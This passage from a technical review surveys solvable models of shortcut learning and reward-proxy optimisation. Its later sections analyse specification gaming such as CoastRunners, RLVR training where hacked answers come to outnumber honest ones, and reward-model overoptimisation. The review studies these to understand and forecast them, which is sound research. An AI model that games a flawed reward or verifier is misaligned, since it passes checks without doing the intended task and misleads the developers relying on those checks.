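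### Core and spurious features in regression

A solvable model can include a rival rule by giving each of two groups of inputs its own teacher. *Bias-inducing geometries* (2022) uses this setup to study fairness, varying how closely the two teachers agree and how well group membership predicts the label. Where the teachers disagree, a single linear rule cannot be right for both groups.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculate how much a model relies on a spurious feature when every input also contains a core feature. The core feature x (such as a boat) and the spurious feature y (such as the blue water behind it) have d coordinates each. The label g is a linear function of x plus noise, and y is related to the label only through its correlation with x. The model is a linear regression with 2d weights that minimises the average squared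 error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

To measure reliance, Bombari and Mondelli keep the background, replace the boat with an unrelated object and calculate the covariance C between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the background has C = 0. When d and the number of examples n are both large, C is close to

C = θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ,

where θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The number τ is an effective penalty that solves

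1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ].

The formula is easier to read in a simple case. Suppose that every coordinate has variance 1, and that each core coordinate has correlation c with one spurious coordinate and none with the rest. It then reduces to

C = c²τ / ((1 + τ)² − c²).

Reliance is zero at τ = 0, rises to a maximum at τ = √(1 − c²), and then falls because a very strong penalty shrinks all of the model's outputs.

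The regression has 2d weights, so the load is n/(2d), and the interpolation threshold is at a load of 1. As λ shrinks to zero, τ and the average reliance both go to zero above the threshold. Below it, many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly, and the vanishing penalty selects the one with the smallest weights. This solution spreads its weight over correlated coordinates, including the spurious ones, and τ stays positive. The results for c = 0.9 are as follows.

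| Load, n/2d | Reliance on the spurious feature, C |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 1 or more | 0 |

For comparison, the best prediction from the spurious half alone would have C = 0.81. Reliance starts at the interpolation threshold, as the load drops below 1. In this simple case, it peaks at a load of one half for every value of c.

The average test error follows a different curve. With noisy labels, it grows without limit as the load approaches 1, exactly where average reliance on the shortcut vanishes. Its peak is therefore a misleading sign of shortcut use. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) likewise finds that worst-group error can behave very differently from average error.

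Regularisation can create the same reliance far above the threshold. At a load of 2, where the unpenalised regression ignores the background, a penalty of λ ≈ 0.33 returns C to its maximum of 0.28. Ordinary tuning also tends to increase reliance. Under some conditions on the data, including enough examples per dimension, Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance still increases with λ. The background helps predict the label as long as the test images have the same correlation as the training images.

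Bombari and Mondelli's bounds on C also depend on the covariance matrix. The bounds are looser when x largely determines y, and when a few directions account for most of the variation in y. The second property is their measure of how simple the spurious feature is. When they made the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks less simple by spreading this variation more evenly across directions, reliance on the backgrounds fell.

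Wide networks bring back the μ's of the rules-and-facts model. Bombari and Mondelli study a network with p adjustable weights on top of a random, fixed first layer, where p grows faster than n. On new inputs, its outputs are almost the same as those of a linear regression with the penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ⋆²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(pμ₁²).

The first term remains even when λ is zero, however large p is. The nonlinearity that lets a wide network store facts therefore also acts as a hidden penalty, which can make the network rely on the shortcut. In one experiment with d = 400 and n = 2,000, a network with the common tanh activation had λ̃ ≈ 0.05 and clearly relied on the spurious feature, while one with a nearly linear activation had λ̃ ≈ 0.005 and hardly relied on it.

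The interpolation threshold thus marks the start of shortcut use only for linear regression without a penalty. In the other cases, reliance on the shortcut depends mainly on λ, the covariance of the data and the activation function. The result for wide networks requires p to be much larger than n, so it cannot show whether reliance peaks at the network's own interpolation threshold, where p is close to n.

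### Regularities that arise by chance

A misleading rule can also appear by accident. Suppose a dataset has 10 examples with random labels and 1,000 random features, where every label and feature value is +1 or −1. Each feature has a 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512, chance of matching all ten labels either as it is or with its sign reversed. About two of the thousand features will therefore fit the labels perfectly, even though they don't help predict the labels of new examples.

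Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, calculate the largest α for which a perceptron can fit αN random labels using only a fraction ρ of its N inputs. If the inputs are chosen at random, the perceptron has ρN weights and the usual limit applies, α = 2ρ. Choosing the best possible set of inputs raises the limit.

Up to α = ρ, every choice of inputs allows a perfect fit. Between ρ and 2ρ, a few choices fail but typical ones still work. Above 2ρ, typical choices fail but exponentially many unusual ones still work, until none do at a higher load. Xu and colleagues estimate this last threshold by counting the successful choices with the replica method. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that all the copies in the calculation are interchangeable, which is false above 2ρ. They also ran a greedy search, which adds one input at a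 time, on perceptrons with 64, 128 and 256 inputs. The search fitted random labels beyond 2ρ but did not reach the estimated threshold.

If a small set of selected inputs separates more examples than the new threshold allows, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the set may still be a shortcut. The position of the stars and moons in the images of Geirhos and colleagues would pass this test, because its link with the label was real throughout the training data.

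Because all the labels are random, this model has no right answer for a shortcut to displace, and it cannot show when shortcut use starts or peaks. It also complicates forecasts based on capacity, because counting the weights a trained network uses will underestimate how much it can fit if training also selected which inputs to use.

### Predictivity and availability

When a rule and a shortcut both fit the data, which one a network learns depends partly on the features themselves. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that its sign matches the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They raise availability by increasing the feature's scale, and lower it by passing the feature through extra nonlinear layers before it reaches the network.

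It can be sensible for a network to use a shortcut to some extent, since a less predictive feature may still carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data and count only its excess reliance on the shortcut as bias. They trained networks on 3,200 examples with a core feature of predictivity 0.9. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

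A calculation for very wide two-layer networks shows that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × m. Here a is the feature's scale and m is its strength, defined so that the feature's predictivity equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m. In the same calculation, a linear network has no bias towards available features.

If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 (m = 1.28), a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 (m = 1.04) outweighs it once the shortcut's scale is more than 1.24 times as large. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.6 needs about 5 times the scale. The calculation predicts the direction of the bias better than its size, because it approximates the ReLU kernel and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

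The same two properties affect networks trained on photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise birds. When they raised the predictivity of the background, the classifier's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell by much more than an optimal classifier's would. Making the bird larger or removing colour from the background improved accuracy on these images.

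The rule a × m includes neither the load nor the capacity, but this is weaker evidence against a threshold than it seems. The calculation assumes infinite width and uses the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample, so it could not have revealed an effect of load. It does show that the same network can make opposite choices on two datasets of the same size because one feature has a different scale.

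### Phase diagrams of shortcut use

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, study a model much like the one with cows and camels. It has a core feature, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, and about a thousand noise coordinates. They draw phase diagrams for this model, which divide a plane into regions of different behaviour, as a chart of temperature and pressure does for ice, water and steam. One axis is the scale of the shortcut and the other is the variance of the noise.

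The diagrams compare two linear classifiers. Logistic regression learns to predict the label from the input. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) models the inputs of each class and assigns each new input to the class it fits better. With 32 training examples, logistic regression does better on both ordinary and shifted test data when the noise is low. LDA does better on both when the noise is high, because logistic regression overfits. Between these two regions, logistic regression does better on ordinary data by using the shortcut, but LDA does better once the shortcut stops working.

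The boundaries depend on how reliable the core feature is. When its standard deviation is 0.15, the core feature identifies the class almost perfectly, and LDA puts almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 examples. Logistic regression keeps substantial weight on the shortcut until it has thousands of examples. When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test data.

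The two classifiers have the same number of weights and see the same examples, so load alone cannot explain why only one of them uses the shortcut. A capacity threshold might still matter within logistic regression. With 1,026 weights, its random-label capacity is about 2,050 examples, the same order of magnitude as the "thousands" of examples required before it stops using the shortcut. But the diagrams fix both the number of examples and the number of dimensions, so they do not show whether that requirement would change with its capacity.

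A different result concerns the number of examples needed to learn the rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, consider a label that is +1 when two of the d input coordinates differ and −1 when they match. A two-layer network can learn this rule from roughly d examples multiplied by a power of log d. They then add a shortcut by making a third coordinate agree with the label in all but a small share of cases, which shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows.

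At roughly the sample size that was enough to learn the rule alone, the network now follows the third coordinate, which is the shortcut. It gets almost every ordinary case right and almost every exception wrong. Preliminary simulations suggest that if exceptions make up a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut. A threshold calculated for the rule alone would have predicted success at a sample size where the network still fails on the exceptions.

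## How data and training time decide between a shortcut and the rule

A network can follow a shortcut early in training and the rule later, even though its capacity stays the same. In some theories, this switch happens after a certain number of examples, and in others after a certain number of training steps. Either threshold could help predict whether a model of fixed size will use a shortcut.

### Weighing fit against complexity

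Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian learner chooses among solutions in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. The learner starts with a probability for every setting. After n examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on those examples.

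A solution's total probability also depends on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. Settings with a loss more than about 1/n above the local minimum lose most of their probability. The volume of the remaining settings shrinks like n^(−λ), where λ is the local learning coefficient, not the penalty strength λ in earlier formulas. With a single weight w, a loss of w² stays below 1/n over a range proportional to n^(−1/2), so λ = 1/2. A loss of w⁴ has a flatter minimum, with λ = 1/4. A solution with a flatter minimum counts as simpler because its weights need less precision.

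Multiplying e^(−nL) by n^(−λ) and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy, apart from smaller terms:

F = n·L + λ·log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use this formula to compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that fits the data better. Let ΔL be the extra loss of the simple solution and Δλ the extra complexity of the accurate one. Then

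F_simple − F_complex = n·ΔL − Δλ·log n.

The first term grows faster than the second, so the accurate solution eventually becomes more probable. The switch comes when

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL.

If ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 10, then Δλ/ΔL is 1,000. Since the natural logarithm of 9,118 is about 9.118, the two solutions are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. The change is abrupt. At 8,500 examples the simple solution is about 240 times as probable as the accurate one, and at 10,000 the accurate one is about 2,700 times as probable as the simple one.

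A loss gap of 0.01 corresponds to a shortcut that fails on about 1 example in 760, if the rule predicts every label almost perfectly and the shortcut is as confident as its accuracy warrants. The learner therefore switches to the rule after seeing only about a dozen exceptions to the shortcut. With Δλ still at 10, other gaps give the following results.

| Extra loss of the shortcut, ΔL | Examples at which the rule becomes more probable |
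|---|---|
| 0.1 | 650 |
| 0.01 | 9,100 |
| 0.001 | 117,000 |
| 0 | never |

The forecast is sensitive to errors in λ. If Δλ is known only to be between 8 and 12, the crossing for a gap of 0.01 could be anywhere from 7,100 to 11,200 examples. The smaller terms matter less here. For example, a prior that made the simple solution 150 times as probable would delay the switch by only about 560 examples.

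The last row of the table matters most for specification gaming. When a shortcut fits the specification as well as the intended solution does, ΔL is zero and no amount of data favours the rule. If the shortcut is also simpler, more data makes it more probable. When gaming scores better than the intended behaviour, as circling the lagoon did in CoastRunners, the gaming solution takes the rule's place in the formula and the intended solution takes the shortcut's. A gaming solution that is more complex than the intended one then becomes the more probable of the two beyond a certain n, and this n would predict when gaming begins. But calculating it requires the gaming solution's score and λ, so someone would already have to know the loophole.

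Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that it may not find the most probable weights. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers approached a simpler, generalising solution before a more complex, memorising one. This order matches the theory if more training steps have the same effect as more examples.

### The same trade-off in reinforcement learning

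*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to agents that learn from rewards. Regret, the difference between the best achievable expected return and the policy's own, replaces the loss, and n counts episodes instead of labelled examples. If ΔG is the extra regret of the simpler policy, the switch comes at n / log n = Δλ / ΔG.

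Their proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. This holds in a deterministic environment if the model can represent an optimal policy, but in a random environment a lucky episode can earn more. The crossing formula also ignores smaller terms, and Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior could delay the switch or remove it.

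They tested the idea with a mouse that searches for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left corner, passing through any cheese on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret stayed roughly constant within each phase and dropped quickly between phases. Across 25 training runs, the average estimates of λ were 28, 126 and 329 for the three phases, so complexity rose as regret fell.

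If training stopped during the second phase, the agent would look for the corner rather than the cheese. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, the agent never learned to look elsewhere. Here ΔG = 0, since both strategies earn the same reward.

The timing also depended on the discount factor, which determines how much reward the mouse loses for each step of delay. When the mouse lost less reward per step, it stayed longer in its first phase and sometimes skipped the second. The formula predicts the longer stay, since a smaller loss per step reduces the extra regret of a poor route. It does not yet predict the training step at which the phase ends, because that would require converting gradient steps to n, a problem Elliott and colleagues leave open.

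They also apply the argument to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better if that simple pattern fits the preference data about as well as a complex judgement of quality. Training a policy on its scores then amplifies the error. But in their general argument, a misaligned policy is one with too much regret, and the optimal policy is safe. When regret is measured against a flawed reward, the policy with the least regret may be the one that games it.

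### Successive biases in a linear classifier

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly how a linear classifier with d weights changes during gradient descent. The inputs form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. In the simplest case, both clusters follow the same linear rule, but one contains mostly positive labels and the other mostly negative ones, which makes cluster membership a spurious feature.

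The classifier sees each example once, so the number of training steps equals the number of examples. Jain and colleagues measure time as t, the number of examples divided by d. In the limit of large d, a few averages describe the whole training run. One is the alignment M between the classifier's weights and the line joining the clusters, and another is the alignment with the rule. They settle on the timescales

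τ_M = 1 / (η(v + Δ)) and τ_R = 1 / (ηΔ),

where η sets the size of each training step, v is the squared distance of the cluster centres from the origin, and Δ is the average variance within the clusters. Because v is positive, the spurious feature always has the shorter timescale.

In one of the paper's examples, η = 0.5, v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, and cluster membership gives the right label 90 percent of the time. The timescales are 0.12 and 20, so a classifier with 1,000 weights aligns with the clusters after about 120 examples but needs about 20,000 to learn the rule. It then stops relying on the spurious feature and aligns almost perfectly with the rule.

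Since the classifier has one weight per input coordinate, t is also the load. The capacity threshold for random labels, t = 2, lies between the two timescales, and nothing special happens there. Halving η would double both timescales without changing capacity. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses similar equations to study training controls such as learning-rate schedules.

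When the two clusters follow slightly different rules, the classifier can favour first one group and then the other. Jain and colleagues first place both clusters at the origin, which removes the spurious feature. The classifier then improves faster at first on the group with the higher variance. With a small learning rate, it ends up favouring the group whose share of the data multiplied by its standard deviation is larger. It can therefore end up favouring a common group with low variance, despite improving more slowly on that group early in training.

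Separate clusters add an earlier phase. In one example, group A supplies 75 percent of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while group B has a variance of 0.5. Group A does better first because it is more common and its labels are less balanced. Group B then overtakes it because of its higher variance. Group A finally regains the lead because its share of the data times the square root of its variance is larger (0.75 × √0.1 ≈ 0.24, compared with 0.25 × √0.5 ≈ 0.18). The three timescales are about 0.3, 84 and 167.

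Jain and colleagues found similar reversals when they trained two-layer networks to detect rotated digits and to classify small photographs. The group with the highest error partway through training may therefore not be the group with the highest error at the end.

### How a shortcut can suppress the rule

In the linear model, the classifier learns the shortcut first and the rule later. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task, the rule compares the first two coordinates and the shortcut is the third. There, the shortcut keeps the rule from developing. Let q be the share of exceptions to the shortcut. Training goes through three phases.

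The first phase lasts only about √(log d / d)/η steps. Each hidden unit has an output weight and a weight on the shortcut coordinate. These two weights may start with opposite signs, but by the end of the phase their signs match in every unit.

During the second phase, which lasts about log(log d)/η steps, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for the rule grow at a similar rate, but their starting push is smaller by a factor of about √d. This is because the shortcut coordinate predicts the label by itself, while neither of the first two coordinates does. A hidden unit is therefore pushed towards the rule only to the extent that it already combines those two in the right way. The network now follows the shortcut on almost all inputs.

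The third phase takes up most of training. With the logistic loss, an example changes the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives the wrong label. As the shortcut makes the network confident about ordinary examples, their influence shrinks like e^(−γ), where γ is the average confidence margin, and the rule weights grow more slowly as a result. The exceptions push the shortcut weights down with a strength of about q, so the shortcut keeps growing only while e^(−γ) is greater than q. By the end of the period the theorem covers, γ has reached about log(log d), which makes e^(−γ) about 1/log d. This is why q must be much smaller than 1/log d.

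The proof also assumes small initial weights, large batches and a suitable learning rate. The result holds for any number of hidden units from somewhat above (log d)^5 up to a large power of d.

The theorem covers a limited number of steps, of order log(d)/η, and does not prove that the shortcut lasts for ever. If q stays constant as d grows, the shortcut weights stop growing when γ = log((1 − q)/q). In a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the rule then grows at the rate

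2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

per unit of time, with time measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate. Starting from a rule weight of 0.001, this formula implies that cutting the exceptions from 10 percent to 1 percent makes the rule take about 4.6 times as long to overtake the shortcut. A further cut to 0.1 percent multiplies the time by another 6.8.

These ratios are a rough guide, because real hidden units affect one another. In a simulation with 100 coordinates, 10 hidden units and 10 percent exceptions, the rule was still strongly suppressed in the last phase. With more exceptions, some hidden units learned the rule while others kept the shortcut.

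### A solvable model of learning from rewards

*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies a perceptron, called the student, that learns from rewards instead of labels. In each episode, the student makes T yes-or-no decisions, each about a new random input. A teacher perceptron defines the right answers, but the student has no access to them. In the basic version, the student receives a reward at the end of the episode if all T decisions were right, and the update reinforces every decision in the episode.

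For large d, two quantities describe training: the student's alignment with the teacher and the length of its weight vector. If the length is fixed, their equations reduce to one for the overlap R:

dR/dt = ((η₁ + η₂)/√(2π)) (1 − R²) P^(T−1) − (R/2T) [(η₁² − η₂²) P^T + η₂²].

Here t is the number of episodes divided by d, η₁ is the learning rate times the reward for success, and η₂ is the learning rate times the penalty for failure. A single decision is right with probability P = 1 − arccos(R)/π. The first term moves the student towards the teacher, and the second is the noise that the updates add.

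A student that starts at random makes each decision correctly with probability P = 1/2. With 12 decisions and no penalty, it earns a reward in only 1 of 4,096 episodes, so R barely changes at first. At R = 0.9 it succeeds about once in six episodes, and learning is fast. The scarcity of rewards causes this long plateau and rapid rise, which could be mistaken for a capacity threshold. A longer episode lengthens the plateau even though the network stays the same.

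A small penalty shortens the plateau because failures also change the weights. A larger one can trap the student at a low R. For 13 decisions and η₁ = 1, the equation has one stable value of R until η₂ reaches about 0.25, when a second appears. At η₂ = 0.3, a student that starts at random stops at R ≈ 0.06 and gets 48 percent of decisions wrong. A student that starts above R ≈ 0.33 reaches R ≈ 0.96 and gets 9 percent wrong. Patel and colleagues call this regime "hybrid-hard" and the regimes with one stable value "easy". The change between regimes is a first-order transition, but it depends on the penalty and episode length. With eight decisions the hybrid-hard regime is smaller, and with few enough it disappears.

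Patel and colleagues also tried a more lenient reward, which the student earns when at least n of its T decisions are right. The student learns faster at first but is less accurate later, because the update also reinforces the wrong decisions in rewarded episodes. They saw the same pattern in a video game about dodging projectiles, where agents with four lives learned faster than agents with one life, but the agents with one life eventually did better.

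The student cannot game any of these end-of-episode rewards, including the lenient one. Expected reward depends only on P and always rises with P, so a policy with a higher expected reward is also more accurate. This makes each reward unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The student's decisions also do not affect its later inputs, so it has no equivalent of the lagoon to discover. Lower accuracy under the lenient reward is a failure of learning, since a perfect student would still earn the most.

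### Later models and rewards with loopholes

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, add two stages before reinforcement learning. The model first learns a compressed representation of unlabelled data, then trains on labels that are sometimes wrong. With more unlabelled data, the lowest achievable error falls smoothly, in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples per dimension. Training on labels before reinforcement learning shortens the plateau caused by rare rewards. They found the same effect in a 1-billion-parameter language model learning to solve school mathematics problems.

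They also calculate how a lenient reward affects learning. Early learning is 36 times as fast when the reward requires 8 of 10 decisions to be right as when it requires all 10, if the learning rate is constant and the weights can grow freely. But if the reward allows even one mistake, the error eventually falls only as 1/log t, while under the strict reward it falls as √(log t / t). By these formulas, training from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 halves the error under the lenient reward and divides it by about 22 under the strict one. The teacher still defines the reward, so this model has no loophole either.

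*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours hacked answers over correct ones that earn the same reward. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program checks each answer and returns pass or fail.

Suppose a model chooses among a hack, an honest solution and a failure, and has one adjustable score for each. The hack and the honest solution both get a reward of 1, and the failure gets 0. Under ordinary policy-gradient training, the score of each rewarded option rises at a rate proportional to how often the model chooses it, so the ratio of the more common option to the less common one grows. If hacks start at 2 percent of attempts and honest solutions at 1 percent, hacks outnumber honest solutions by about 50 to 1 once 99 percent of attempts pass.

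The update rule also matters. With the same number of adjustable scores and the same reward, the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how often the model chooses each option, would keep the ratio at 2 to 1 throughout.

### Where model size enters

The solvable models put their thresholds in different quantities, and the size of the network enters each in a different way.

| Model | What determines the switch or plateau | Role of network size |
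|---|---|---|
| Free-energy formula | Number of examples, Δλ and ΔL | Can change λ, and decides whether the network can represent the rule |
| Linear classifier of Jain and colleagues | Learning rate, cluster distance and variance | More weights require proportionally more examples |
| XOR network of LaBonte and Muthukumar | Share of exceptions, number of steps | None within a wide range of widths |
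| RL perceptron | Episode length, reward and penalty | More weights require proportionally more episodes |

In the linear classifier and the RL perceptron, training time scales with the number of weights, and so does the capacity threshold. Capacity can therefore indicate how training time changes with the number of weights, but not how long training takes.

The free-energy formula depends on λ, which is a property of each solution, not of the whole network. The mouse's network had the same capacity throughout, so the differences in λ between its three strategies cannot be calculated from random-label capacity.

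These models also leave out the possibility that a network uses its capacity to memorise exceptions to a shortcut. The linear classifier, the XOR network and the RL perceptron all train on new inputs at every step, so they can't memorise exceptions through repetition. A network trained repeatedly on the same examples might keep a shortcut that these models predict it would abandon, if it has room to store the exceptions, as in the cows and camels example from Bayat and colleagues.

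## Thresholds in the theory of optimising a flawed reward

When a student network learns from a teacher's labels, a wrong solution can at best match the teacher's training score, because the teacher makes no mistakes. With a flawed reward, a wrong solution can score higher than the intended one. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon earned more points than racing, so better optimisation led away from the intended behaviour.

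A learner that chooses its actions also changes its own data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a reward model whose training data always link longer answers with higher quality. A policy rewarded for length will soon write answers longer than any in those data, where the link no longer holds. The RL perceptron has neither problem, because its rewards always favour accuracy and its decisions do not affect its inputs.

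With a flawed reward, the useful threshold is therefore how far a learner can push the proxy before the true reward starts to fall.

### Which rewards are hackable

A proxy is hackable, in the terms of Skalse and colleagues, if some change of policy raises it but lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

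This second proxy is safe only if the robot cannot act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing earns an average of 0.5 from both rewards. One that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but 1 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the two rewards increase in different directions, some change in those frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Restricting the agent to policies that already score well on the proxy does not solve the problem.

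Almost any error therefore makes a reward hackable, regardless of model size. The definition does not predict when a learner will start to hack the reward, because that depends on the path the learner takes through the possible policies.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this path geometrically. It describes each policy by a vector η, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The expected reward is the dot product η · R, where R lists the reward for each action in each state. In a finite environment, the possible vectors fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

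The proxy and the true reward are two directions in this space. The angle θ between them shows how wrong the proxy is, once any components that cannot affect the ranking of policies have been removed.

Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can only continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

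For example, suppose a policy has two coordinates, x and y, where x cannot exceed 1 and y cannot exceed 2. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y, so θ is about 53 degrees. From (0, 0), training moves in a straight line to (1, 0.5), and the true reward rises from 0 to 1.5. After that, only y can increase, so the proxy rises from 2.5 to 4 while the true reward falls back to 0.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. Training should end before the first step for which

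[J_proxy(π_next) − J_proxy(π)] / ‖η_next − η‖ < sin(θ) ‖R_proxy‖.

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, which equals cos(φ) ‖R_proxy‖ for a step at an angle φ to the proxy direction. The true reward could point up to θ further from the step than the proxy does, so it is certain to rise only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos(φ) > sin(θ). In the example, the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance at first, which is more than the right side's 1.79. Along the face it gains only 1, so training stops at (1, 0.5), where the true reward peaks.

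The rule is meant to prevent a fall in any true reward within θ of the proxy, so it can stop too soon. If the true reward had been x + 2y, which is also within 53 degrees of the proxy, continuing along the face would have raised it from 2 to 5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids and trees. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

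To use the rule, a developer needs an upper bound on θ, and the guarantee fails if that bound is too low. The analysis also assumes the agent can adopt any policy, so the size of its network does not affect where the true reward peaks.

### Choosing the best of n answers

A developer can also apply optimisation pressure without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest proxy score. Because the language model stays the same, the effect of extra pressure is easier to calculate.

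*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the model's answers, from 0 to 1. The best of n answers has the probability density n uⁿ⁻¹, which moves towards 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u, the expected true reward is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Suppose that r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. The true reward then increases with the proxy up to about the 95th percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The integral gives

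f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100),

which peaks at n = 10. The expected true reward is 0.49 for a single answer and 0.82 for the best of 10, but it is back to 0.49 for the best of 100.

The paper's main theorem is that, as pressure increases, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem assumes two things about the sampling method. More pressure must favour higher-scoring answers over lower-scoring ones, and a small increase in pressure must change an answer's probability by a proportion that rises with the answer's score. Best-of-n sampling satisfies both assumptions.

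The paper also assumes that the true reward is bounded, but this does not guarantee that the expected true reward keeps falling once it starts to fall. If r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the expected true reward rises until n is about 4, falls until n is about 26, and then rises again. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

For best-of-n sampling, the conclusion does hold if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. Integrating by parts and differentiating gives

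f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) uⁿ (−ln u) du.

Let c be the percentile at which the true reward starts to fall. Percentiles below c contribute gains to this integral, and those above c contribute losses. Increasing n shrinks the factor uⁿ, but less at high percentiles, so once the losses outweigh the gains, they do so for every larger n. The true reward can therefore switch from rising to falling only once as n increases.

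A developer can forecast this turning point with the paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, which estimates it from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores, without trying every value of n. But true scores may be expensive, and the estimate depends on a small number of extreme answers. For example, half of the answers selected by best-of-100 sampling come from the top 0.7 percent.

### Fitted curves for language models

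*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the true reward of language models changes as they are optimised against a proxy reward. The experiments date from 2022 and used GPT-3 models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges, and its scores counted as the true reward. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were then trained on its preferences between pairs of answers.

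The paper measures pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting policy. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the paper uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the true reward:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

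The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the later loss, and each method has its own values of both. The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n sampling, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that d.

The paper plots its coefficients without listing their values, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

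| Method | α | β | Divergence at the peak | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 nats (n ≈ 147) | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.25 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 nats | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.32 | 70 nats | 2.68 |

Cutting β by a fifth moves both peaks outwards, but the reinforcement learning peak moves much further because its position depends exponentially on α/β.

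Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the peak did not move suddenly at any size. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then fitted new data with up to 60,000.

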